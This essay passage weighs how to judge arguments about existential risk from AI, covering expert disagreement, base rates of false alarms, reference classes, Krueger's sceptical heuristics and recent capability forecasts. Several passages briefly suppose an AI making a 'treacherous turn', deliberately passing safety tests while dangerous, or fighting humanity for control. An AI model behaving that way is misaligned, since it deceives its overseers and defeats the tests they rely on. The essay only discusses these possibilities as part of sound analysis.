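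Machine-learning researchers know how people build and train AI systems, but many have never studied the case for existential risk. Safety researchers have studied it, but many chose the work because they were worried. Their estimates can be very high. In interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania, Palisade calls its sample unrepresentative because it approached people through its own contacts and safety teams are over-represented.

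Selection can also lower machine-learning researchers' estimates of the risk. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to build it, and people who leave the field or never enter it do not answer surveys of the field. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

The true-believer objection applies less to people who changed their minds after they were established in the field. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades before he began to warn about them. According to 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, he wrote in October 2026 that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many researchers at the frontier have only recently come to expect one soon. If so, these researchers did not choose their careers because they expected an explosion, though they may have influenced one another since.

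A better approach is to ask who is an expert on each premise. The engineers who train AI systems are well placed to judge whether those systems will become much more capable. Safety researchers work more closely on whether the systems would have harmful goals. If a premise involves an engineered plague, biologists know more than either group. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a virus depends on sequence, temperature and ordering, and that one misplaced piece ruins the virus. He thinks an attempt would probably fail. His objection weakens the case for one route to extinction, and someone who has to defer to an expert about that route should choose him over Hinton. It has much less bearing on routes that don't depend on a virus.

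### Motives on both sides

Critics accuse the AI companies of using warnings about existential risk as advertising, because a system that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth paying for. They also suspect the companies of wanting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or of drawing attention away from the harm their products already do.

But the same companies and their employees have a lot to lose from a slowdown. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires. When they say that their work may be dangerous, they seem to be speaking against their own interests, which makes the warning more credible. The gain in credibility is smaller when they ask for a coordinated slowdown, because that would hold back their rivals too. Public status is an unlikely motive for the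 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* who withheld their names. On launch day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026).

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said, "This is not a marketing stunt." He claimed that executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, International Business Times reported. If this is true, company statements understate how worried executives are. By contrast, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers of her Palisade interview to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. Sceptics can also have a financial interest, as LeCun does. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that is developing an alternative to language models, and the company will do better if he is right that language models are a dead end.

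To weigh any of these motives, a listener has to ask how likely the person would be to make the claim without believing it. That seems unlikely for an anonymous signatory and easier to imagine for a chief executive who is raising money. The listener learns only whether the speaker is sincere, and a sincere speaker can still have a bad argument.

### Expert opinion for somebody who has the reasons

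When experts disagree, a layperson has to choose between them somehow. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), described five kinds of evidence she could use:

- how well each expert argues and answers the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what qualified judges think of each expert, including their credentials
- each expert's interests and biases
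- each expert's track record

Credentials hardly help in choosing between Hinton and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award. Their track records don't clearly favor either one. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years, but hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists.

Goldman's warning about numbers is directly relevant to screening off. If a guru has followers who believe whatever he believes, then

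P(follower believes | guru believes, claim true) = P(follower believes | guru believes, claim false)

and counting the followers adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. They do not have to be wholly independent of him to add something. It is enough that they would be somewhat less likely to agree with him if he were wrong. An extreme case would be to count AI systems as experts. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Those models learned from human writing, presumably including a good deal about the surveys, so they are nothing like 241 additional experts. More than a thousand employees who work at a handful of companies and read the same papers are better evidence than that, but they are not a thousand independent judgements.

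In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that if I have good grounds to consider someone more reliable than myself, their belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them. She adapted this view from Joseph Raz's account of political authority, and it is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's principle. She defends it by arguing that people who overrule a better judge whenever they feel confident will do worse than people who simply follow that judge.

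We can test this with a doctor who gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and a patient who gets 70% right, with independent errors. In 100 questions they disagree 34 times, and the doctor is right in 27 of those, so the patient should follow the doctor every time, as Zagzebski says. But the doctor's answer is about 95% likely to be right when the patient agrees with it and only about 79% likely when she disagrees. Her own judgement should therefore affect how confident she is, though not which answer she picks. The dispute over AI risk is mostly about how high a probability to give, so replacing one's own reasons entirely with an expert's judgement would discard useful evidence.

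In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly thinks that when people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence disagree, what they should believe depends on both the evidence and their opinions. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one person says 20% while the other says 80%. On the view that peers deserve equal weight, both should move to 50%, regardless of what the evidence supports. Kelly thinks the person who judged the evidence correctly should move less. He accepts that a large number of independent peers can outweigh a person's own reading of the evidence. The difficulty is that both people think they are the one who judged correctly.

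Kelly's view fits AI risk best because hardly anyone has a complete argument and understands all of it. An expert's opinion of a step should add little if the reader has checked that step herself. When she is guessing, she is more like Zagzebski's patient and should rely on someone who knows more.

### How far to defer to Yudkowsky

The best-known case is Yudkowsky himself, who was saying publicly in 2022 that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. That June, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that people should not defer to Yudkowsky any more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. Garfinkel took the risk very seriously and recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, but he objected to people worrying more just because Yudkowsky was so worried.

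Garfinkel gave several examples of dramatic and overconfident predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty, he expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making a breakthrough with little computing power, after which the economy could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Since then, AI progress has depended on enormous computing power and data, which is closer to Hanson's side of the argument. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's case for AI risk in the early 2010s had important gaps, even though Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% at the time.

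Garfinkel called his examples of Yudkowsky's failures cherry-picked and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He later conceded that he had not done enough to show how to weigh these failures against Yudkowsky's long experience and original ideas.

One critic in the comments thought that anyone working on something new will have a mixed record, and that cautious people look reliable mainly because they never commit to anything big. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but recommended correcting for that and then giving his general outlook a lot of weight, since the main use of deference is to find out which ideas deserve attention. Garfinkel answered that an unusually innovative thinker doesn't necessarily have unusually trustworthy probabilities. His readers had already decided to take AI risk seriously, and needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5%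 or 99%.

Another commenter explained that someone choosing between work on AI risk and work on pandemics needs to know how likely AI doom is, not just that Yudkowsky has interesting ideas. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone (a figure the commenter had only heard attributed to Yudkowsky second-hand), preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000. If the chance of AI doom is below 50%, it makes a lasting difference in more than half of cases.

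Yudkowsky's own principle implies that his record should matter less to people who have studied his arguments. Garfinkel's evidence is mainly relevant to the gap between the probability those arguments support and the higher one Yudkowsky announces. To accept the higher probability, a reader would have to trust judgement that Yudkowsky has not managed to put into the arguments, and his past forecasts are some of the best evidence of how good that judgement is.

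## Heuristics drawn from similar past claims

Sceptics cite the record of everyone who has ever predicted disaster more often than Yudkowsky's old forecasts, which are evidence about one man's judgement. A commenter on King's post had friends who quickly pointed out that they had heard many predictions of doom and that none had come true. Two other heuristics also use a base rate from the past as a prior for AI: extreme predictions usually fail, and human wealth has grown for 12,000 years. The science fiction heuristic differs because it concerns how ideas reach people.

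### What an argument does to a prior

A reader who has studied a paper about machine goals still has to take the failures of earlier prophecies into account, because those failures, unlike an expert's opinion, don't depend on anything in the paper.

Suppose a reader gives the paper's argument a likelihood ratio of 20. If her prior was 1%, her odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. If her prior was 10%, they rise from 1:9 to 20:9, or about 69%. Two people who agree about every line of the argument can therefore end up on opposite sides of 50% if their priors differ.

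| Prior | Likelihood ratio of 5 | Likelihood ratio of 20 | Likelihood ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |

A person with a 10% prior gives the claim odds 11 times higher than a person with a 1% prior. Reading the argument multiplies both people's odds by the same number, so the ratio between them stays at 11. This is why a base rate still matters after someone has read the argument, while a speaker's motives mostly stop mattering.

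A strong enough argument can still overcome a low prior. Someone who starts at 10% needs a likelihood ratio of 81 to reach 90%, and someone who starts at 1% needs 891. The choice of starting point therefore matters a great deal, but people who say that doomsayers are always wrong seldom explain how they counted past cases.

### How often alarms turn out to be false

The most careful count of false alarms concerns health and the environment. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67–95% on the scale they used), that the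 risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 met this standard. Hansen and Tickner published the whole list in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency. The totals are as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Radon gas in houses |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Somebody raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
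| The critics had looked at only some of the possible harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would have created another one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

In the swine flu case, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The strain resembled the flu that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, so the US government set out to vaccinate the entire population. It stopped after vaccinating about 40 million people because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare neurological disease, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, since much of the science at the time suggested that the flu would return, and it might have killed millions. The other three false positives were the artificial sweetener saccharin, the irradiation of food, and a maize disease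 called southern corn leaf blight.

The count of four false positives out of 88, which seems to be strong evidence against the doomsayer heuristic, depends heavily on how the study defines a false positive. Most people would call the MMR vaccine scare a false alarm, but the study doesn't count it as one because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. If every unregulated alarm and every undecided case eventually proved false, the total would be 47 out of 88, slightly more than half. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also disputes the study's classification of 28 risks as real. He argues that the study used questionable criteria, such as treating ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, and that even a non-existent risk could be classified as real under such criteria. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but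 maintain that genuine false positives are rare.

The 88 cases also can't be used to estimate what share of all alarms are false, because they are alarms that critics had picked out as false. But they show that a list of notorious false alarms can contain many real dangers, including acid rain, the thinning of the ozone layer and global warming. A sceptic with such a list in mind should check it before using it as a base rate.

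Much less of this applies to claims about extinction. Nobody on the list warned that humanity would die out, and scientists could usually study the suspected harm in animals or in people who had already been exposed. A risk can also be real but much smaller than people warned. A US government programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east, but that most forests showed no known harm. Hansen and Tickner reasonably count that as a real risk, but anyone who had predicted the death of America's forests would still have been wrong.

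So the study weakens the heuristic about doomsayers more than the one about extreme predictions. Extinction is one kind of disaster, so it can't be more probable than disaster in general and is presumably far less probable. If one warning in three pointed to a real danger, and one real danger in thirty proved as bad as the most extreme version of the warning, the prior for the extreme version would be about 1%. Those fractions are invented, but a sceptic could defend similar ones without claiming that warnings about technology are usually false.

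### When a narrower class replaces a broad one

The best reply to a low base rate is that it was calculated for the wrong class. A driver might ask for cheaper insurance because he is careful. The insurer learns almost nothing by moving him into the class of drivers who call themselves careful, because nearly all drivers do. But if he has driven for ten years without an accident, the insurer can look up how often such drivers crash and charge him based on that rate instead of the rate for all drivers.

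The same can happen with alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 past alarms were justified, a base rate of 1%. Suppose also that independent specialists checked 48 of the 1,000 and agreed with the people who raised them, and that 8 of those 48 were justified. For a new alarm that has passed the same kind of check, the right starting point is 8 in 48, or about 17%, because the 1% base rate adds no information once we know the alarm has passed.

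A 1% prior and a likelihood ratio of 20 also give 17%, because choosing a narrower class and multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio are two ways of doing the same calculation. The specialists agreed with 8 of the 10 justified alarms and 40 of the 990 unjustified ones, so their agreement was about 20 times more common when the alarm was justified. Someone who moves AI risk into a class where alarms are more often justified because the argument for it is good, and then raises the probability again for the same reason, has counted the argument twice.

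Whether a claim can fairly be judged against a narrower class of past cases depends on the feature that defines the class. An outsider must be able to check which cases have the feature, and past cases with it must have turned out differently from those without it. The person proposing the narrower class should also accept the feature as grounds for taking other alarms more seriously, including ones she finds silly. "This time there is a detailed argument" is a poor candidate, since plenty of failed prophets had detailed arguments. "The people building the technology share the worry" is better, because it is less common and anyone can verify it, but somebody would still have to find out how earlier alarms of that kind turned out.

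Adding features to the reference class until AI is its only member is special pleading, which means making an exception for one's own case without a good reason. A class with one member whose outcome nobody knows has no base rate. Somebody who believes that AI is unlike anything before it may be right, but she has to get her prior from somewhere else and can't claim that history supports it. Sceptics can cheat in the other direction by making the class so broad that it includes every sect that has predicted a date for the end of the world.

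### Reference class tennis

Forecasters take the inside view when they base an estimate on the details of a case, and the outside view when they base it on similar past cases. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* traces the distinction to a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Dan Lovallo. LessWrong's *Inside/outside view* describes an experiment that favours the outside view. Students who had pictured how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so thinking about the details had made the forecasts worse.

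Robin Hanson concluded that people who forecast the distant future should look for similar cases instead of trying to picture what will happen. Yudkowsky replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", which *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017) describes as each side arguing that an example does or doesn't belong in the class, depending on which helps its case. Shoppers who predict from past Christmases can avoid this dispute because one Christmas is much like another, but people forecasting the arrival of superhuman AI have no earlier arrivals to compare it with.

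A commenter on King's post showed how easy it is to find precedents for doom. The commenter asked why our civilisation should be special when every other one has collapsed. Almost every species has also died out; *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts the figure at over 99%. Every other species in the genus *Homo* is extinct too, and the commenter claimed that the usual cause was another species of *Homo*. These precedents only make doom in general seem less unusual, and the commenter admitted that none of them points to AI in particular.

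King replied that these classes would still leave humanity perhaps a thousand or a million years, so people should save their money now and pay for AI safety research later, when it will be easier. The arithmetic supports him on species. If a typical species lasts a million years, its chance of dying out in a given century is about 0.01%, much lower than the priors most sceptics would offer. If a typical civilisation lasts a thousand years, its chance of ending in a given century is about 10%, but people usually outlive their civilisations. The genus *Homo* is the closest match to the worry about AI, since both concern what happens when a more capable rival appears, but it is a small class and researchers disagree about why its members disappeared.

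Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, would call the last example an analogy, which he describes as a reference class with lower standards, with fewer cases and looser similarities between them. He had noticed people using "outside view" for many other things, such as extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, or feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He complained that gut feelings were getting credit from the good reputation of reference classes, which rests on evidence. Somebody told him that because nobody has seen advanced AI take off, any attempt to understand it must use the outside view. He thought this "exactly backwards", because the method needs past cases.

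Kokotajlo wanted people to permanently stop using the term "outside view" and name the method they were using instead. One reviewer found that too absolute, because remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's predictions. The reviewer suggested asking people what they mean by the term. Kokotajlo called this version "very sensible" but stood by his own. The milder rule is enough for arguments about AI risk. If a sceptic says the outside view counts against the risk, the useful reply is to ask which cases she has in mind and how many there are.

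Even a proper reference class depends on someone's judgment of which cases are similar, so *Multitudinous outside views* warns that it may be "inside-views all the way down". Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), recommends picking several classes and looking at the statistics for each. If they roughly agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking". For AI, the statistics differ wildly between classes, so by Kahneman's rule the base rates themselves are a reason to study the details.

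A good explanation can settle which past cases apply to a new one. *The Outside View isn’t magic* gives the example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Schools that get money for higher test scores find ways to raise the scores without teaching better. Knowing why this happens also lets us identify where it won't. A central bank can safely target national output, because no factory manager would fake his sales figures to move the national total.

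For doomsayers, this means asking why they were wrong. If they were wrong because alarming stories spread whether or not they are true, the same bias could be at work with AI, and the essay considers human bias one of the few things people can safely generalise about across eras. If they were wrong because people noticed the danger and fixed it in time, the record is reassuring only if people will get the same chance with AI. Advocates who expect a sudden takeover say people won't get that chance, so a sceptic can't answer them just by pointing to past predictions that failed.

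### The 12,000-year trend

King's imaginary sceptic, Bob, starts from the prior that a future chosen at random would be bad for humans, because most ways of arranging the matter in the universe don't include any people. He changes his mind because the total value of what people consume has risen for 12,000 years, through wars, plagues and famines, and follows a straight line on a suitably scaled graph. Only an existential catastrophe would break this trend, so Bob concludes that there won't be one.

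The graph turns out to be an awkward witness for him. Its horizontal axis shows the time left until 2047, and both axes are logarithmic. A straight line on such a graph means that

output = C / (2047 − year)^k

where C and k are constants. If k is 1, for example, output doubles every time the remaining years halve, so it would double between 2007 and 2027, again by 2037, and again by the middle of 2042. It would become infinite in 2047. One commenter pointed out that for later years the formula gives imaginary numbers, and argued that Bob should therefore expect something completely unprecedented within 30 years. King had admitted the problem in a footnote. He added that most people aren't thinking of a formula, only of the general impression that civilisation keeps getting bigger.

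That impression has some value, because humanity survived all 120 centuries of the past 12,000 years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a run of identical results, puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 122, or 0.8%. But the rule assumes that the next century will be like the others. Surviving 120 centuries is evidence that the dangers present throughout them are small, but not that a technology nobody has built yet is safe. The graph up to 2026 could look exactly as it does now even if AI were going to destroy humanity in 2040, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limited their estimate to natural risks that earlier humans also faced, such as asteroids and volcanoes, and left out man-made ones.

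Other commenters doubted that the line measures human welfare. It measures production, which could continue after machines had replaced people. It is also unclear whether the whole trend has one cause. *The Outside View isn't magic* objects to theories that put human evolution, farming and industry on a single curve, because each has its own local explanation and the curve has very few points. A commenter on that essay disagreed, suggesting that changes in how innovations spread might link the last few transitions. If they do, the trend deserves more trust, but it still wouldn't show whether people or machines will consume what is produced.

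### Nobody can observe their own extinction

Some people think the historical record can't count as evidence against extinction. A commenter on King's post called the growth trend "essentially worthless" because a civilisation can have at most one apocalypse and can't look back on it. EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* traces the idea to a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Treating past survival as evidence of safety is like judging how dangerous a war was by interviewing only the soldiers who came home.

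The commenter noted that knowing the fate of other planets would solve the problem, so suppose we knew it. A thousand inhabited planets are safe, with a 1% chance of extinction per century, and another thousand are dangerous, with a 20% chance. After ten centuries, about 904 of the safe planets and 107 of the dangerous ones still have inhabitants. Someone who knows only that her own planet's population has survived should think it about 89% likely (904 out of 1,011) that her planet is safe. A record of survival is therefore evidence of safety, even though every surviving population has one.

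Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, likewise argues against the claim that our inability to observe our own extinction biases estimates from the historical record. The planets example supports his conclusion, but only if one's own existence counts as evidence, which not everybody accepts. If it does count, a long history of survival is a good reason to think that the old dangers were small, though we can infer little from it about a new one.

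Survival is much weaker evidence against people who gave extinction only a modest probability. If ten people had each warned of a separate 10% chance of extinction, and all ten estimates had been correct, humanity would still have had a 35% chance of surviving all ten dangers. Most of the AI researchers in the surveys gave this kind of warning, so they belong in a different reference class from a preacher who was certain about a date.

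### Ideas that arrive through fiction

King's point about the science-fiction heuristic is that bad ideas seldom reach a listener except through fiction. The heuristic doesn't assume that novelists are bad at forecasting, and King thinks they are rather good at it. His point is easier to assess with numbers.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas about the future are sound, meaning that the case for them holds up under examination. Fiction writers use a tenth of the sound ideas and a tenth of the bad ones, so whether an idea appears in fiction is unrelated to whether it is sound. A listener hears of half of all the sound ideas, half of the bad ideas that appear in fiction, and only about one in ninety of the other bad ideas.

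| | In fiction | Not in fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Sound ideas | 10 | 90 |
| Bad ideas | 90 | 810 |
| Sound ideas the listener hears of | 5 | 45 |
| Bad ideas the listener hears of | 45 | 9 |
| Share of the ideas she hears of that are sound | 10% | 83% |

Among all 1,000 ideas, 10% are sound in both columns. Among the ideas she hears of, the percentages differ greatly between the columns, because an idea can reach her either because it is sound or because it is entertaining. Hearing of an idea is usually evidence that it is sound. If the idea could have reached her through films, she loses that evidence and the chance that it is sound returns to 10%. On these numbers, appearing in fiction never lowers that chance below the base rate, so a sceptic who treats a resemblance to *The Terminator* as proof that something is false is claiming much more than the selection effect can support.

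Unlike the base rates, this heuristic no longer applies once someone has examined the case for an idea, provided she is able to judge it. She then knows which row of the table the idea is in, so how it reached her makes no difference. The effect is also weaker if she would have heard of the idea anyway, as anyone who follows AI news in 2026 would have.

Fiction may still distort the details. A commenter on King's post thought that films mostly use AI to stand for human slaves or tyrants, which makes the machines too human, although the stories do capture something about power and conflict. The commenter added that engineers complicate matters by trying to build what they have read about, successfully with tablets and unsuccessfully with jetpacks. Grace's version of the argument requires only a capable system with the wrong goal, so it still stands if a sceptic doubts, with good reason, that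 a computer will wake up one day and hate us.

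## Heuristics about the quality of the case

Four of Krueger's heuristics are guesses a sceptic makes about the case for AI risk before hearing it in full. The sceptic expects no concrete account of the disaster, no testable claims, dangers too distant to plan for, and nothing that matches his own work with AI. He can check these guesses by reading the case. If a guess turns out to be right, it becomes an objection to the argument itself.

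Suppose, using invented figures, that a claim about a future disaster has a 10% prior probability, and that 80% of true claims like it come with a concrete account of how the disaster would happen, compared with 30% of false ones. A sceptic who has seen only a headline is 90% sure that this claim has no such account, so she should put its probability at about 5%. If she then reads the case, she should raise her estimate to 23% if she finds a concrete account and lower it to 3% if she doesn't. Either way she can now ignore the headline, as Yudkowsky's principle implies, but if she finds no concrete account, she should be more sceptical than she was before reading the case.

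### Six heuristics that stayed compelling

In the New Year 2020 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, a contributor called Flo summarized Krueger's list. Flo remembered being critical of AI risk for similar reasons, and advised advocates to frame their pitch carefully to avoid triggering the heuristics. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote much of the newsletter, added that even after knowing the arguments he found six of the eight heuristics "quite compelling", and that all six made him "distinctly more skeptical of AI risk".

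Shah's six heuristics were the four in this section plus the record of doomsayers and the extremity of the prediction. He left out the claims that only outsiders worry and that the idea comes from Hollywood. The theory of screening predicts roughly this, since base rates still matter after someone has read the arguments and the two claims he left out mostly don't. The four in this section are harder to explain, because reading the arguments should have settled whether they were true. Presumably it did, and Shah thought the sceptics had guessed right. For example, he had looked for a concrete threat model and didn't think there was one.

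In the next issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without extra work by people who focus on the long-term future. He said most of his optimism came from the general considerations that there would be warning signs AI researchers wouldn't ignore and that the arguments for the risk were "not watertight". He put the chance of doom at 70% if AI progress came in a sudden jump, though he was very unsure of that figure. Anyone who cites his six heuristics to dismiss the risk should also mention that he found them compelling, still put the risk at about 10%, and worked on reducing it.

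These opinions date from January 2020, and some of what Shah found when he looked has changed since.

### Is there a concrete account?

Krueger's imaginary sceptic asks whether the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything into them, is the best that advocates can do. Advocates can now do better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*, in which AI systems go from fully automating programming to superintelligence within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February 2026, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they reported that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at only about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to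 about 75% in July on preliminary data. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

A sceptic can therefore no longer complain that nobody has said how events might go. She can still point out that the graded predictions cover a year in which nothing superhuman existed, so they don't test what a superhuman system would do. A detailed story is also less likely to come true than a vague one. If it has ten independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are right is about 35%. A detailed story is mainly useful for showing one way a catastrophe could happen, and for letting critics say which step they reject. It is unreasonable for a sceptic to demand details and then dismiss the story for being too specific, because no account could satisfy her.

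Some advocates reply that they don't need the details, because a weak chess player can predict that she will lose to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat her. She can predict this because everybody agrees that the grandmaster is stronger and is trying to win. The corresponding claims about AI, that it will be stronger than humans and will try to win against them, are two of the disputed premises in the case for AI risk.

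A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Krueger's post, *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, objected instead that people who model AI risk can't agree on a common set of elementary assumptions about computation, grounded in physics. The commenter considered this sufficient reason to be sceptical of any particular model. Even if each model is unlikely to be right, the chance that one of them is right can be much higher. For example, if five incompatible models each have a 3% chance of being right, there is a 15% chance that one of them is.

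The heuristic is most useful when a reader can identify exactly which step the account fails to explain. Adam Gleave, another researcher whose views Shah summarised in early 2020, did not see how an AI system that started with no resources or legal protection could fight all of humanity, unless progress came in a jump. That objection is much better than "nobody can explain how it would happen", because an advocate knows which part of her account to defend.

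### Two meanings of "not testable"

The sceptic in Krueger's list calls belief in AI doom "purely a matter of faith" because no observation could refute it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the list thought this confused a difficulty for researchers with a rule about what to believe.

AI safety research lacks quick feedback on a problem that allows only one attempt. This was the main reason the commenter stayed out of the field for years, before coming to think that the problem was worth the trouble. It is also a serious reason to doubt that the research will succeed, and a donor might reasonably spend the money elsewhere because of it. But it doesn't reduce the danger, and if the other premises hold, being unable to practise on the problem increases it.

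The rule about belief is to trust only claims that somebody has verified. The commenter tested it on a biblical example. A man hears that his child will be spared if he puts lamb's blood on the door tonight, and he has to decide before he can observe whether it works. Under the rule, he would ignore the warning. That would be right for most warnings of this kind, but only because most of them are false. He would do better to ask whether anyone can tell in advance which warnings are accurate. A structural engineer can often judge a warning that a balcony will collapse. Whether anyone can do the same for AI depends on the quality of the arguments, so the sceptic still has to assess them.

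The rule also treats the case as a single claim, although people can test some of its premises separately. By early 2020, two of the researchers in Shah's summaries had named evidence that would change their minds. Gleave said he would worry more if there were an arms race, or evidence that training can produce systems that pursue their own goals, and less if AI researchers spontaneously started to work on the relevant problems. Paul Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%. He expected to revise this mainly because of how more powerful systems behaved, for instance if one made a non-catastrophic "treacherous turn", behaving well until it could get away with behaving badly.

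Evidence of this kind must also be able to lower the estimate. Suppose a dangerous system would fail a given test by misbehaving 30% of the time, and a safe one 10% of the time. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of danger, and a pass has one of 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. A single failure should therefore change the estimate more than a single pass, but ten independent passes would divide the odds of danger by about twelve.

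An advocate might object that a treacherous system would pass the tests on purpose. If it passes exactly as often as a safe system does, neither a pass nor a failure is evidence of whether a system is treacherous. The sceptic is right to complain about someone who treats every failure as confirmation and dismisses every pass as deception, because no test result could count against her belief.

### Is it too far off?

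Krueger's version of this heuristic is that nobody can anticipate specific problems with future AI, so people should wait until they can. Shah likewise wrote that such AI was too far off "to do useful work now". Robin Hanson, whose interview Shah also summarised, expected powerful AI to take something like centuries. He thought perhaps a hundred people should pay attention to the problem and that further effort would be wasted until researchers had a concrete design to work with. That advice was sensible given his forecast, but researchers in 2026 can run experiments on systems that write software and operate computers, and many forecasts are now much shorter.

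The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives the systems tasks that people have also completed, and measures each task's difficulty by how long the people took. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and reported that the length of task the leading models could complete had been doubling about every four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working year in about 20 months.

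The same update also contained evidence for sceptics. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train a system on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but not on choosing a promising line of research. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters that he wasn't surprised.

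Naam makes a more general objection to the charts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems handling far shorter tasks in everyday work than on benchmarks. He adds that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Naam has studied the measurements, and his objection is strong because the case for a fast takeoff depends on research, which is messy work.

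But METR also spent from August to October inside one of the companies, Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that the abilities of Anthropic's models on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. It also warned that its index consists of easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the improvement, which is close to Naam's complaint. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, because it said competitors could benefit from it. Readers therefore can't check the argument and have to rely on METR's authority, much as Arthur had to rely on Barry's.

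The report moved some forecasts a long way. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already brought forward the forecast dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than do without it. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but worried that some people were overreacting.

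At the slow end is a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a demanding definition of AGI: better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. (Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting contests.)

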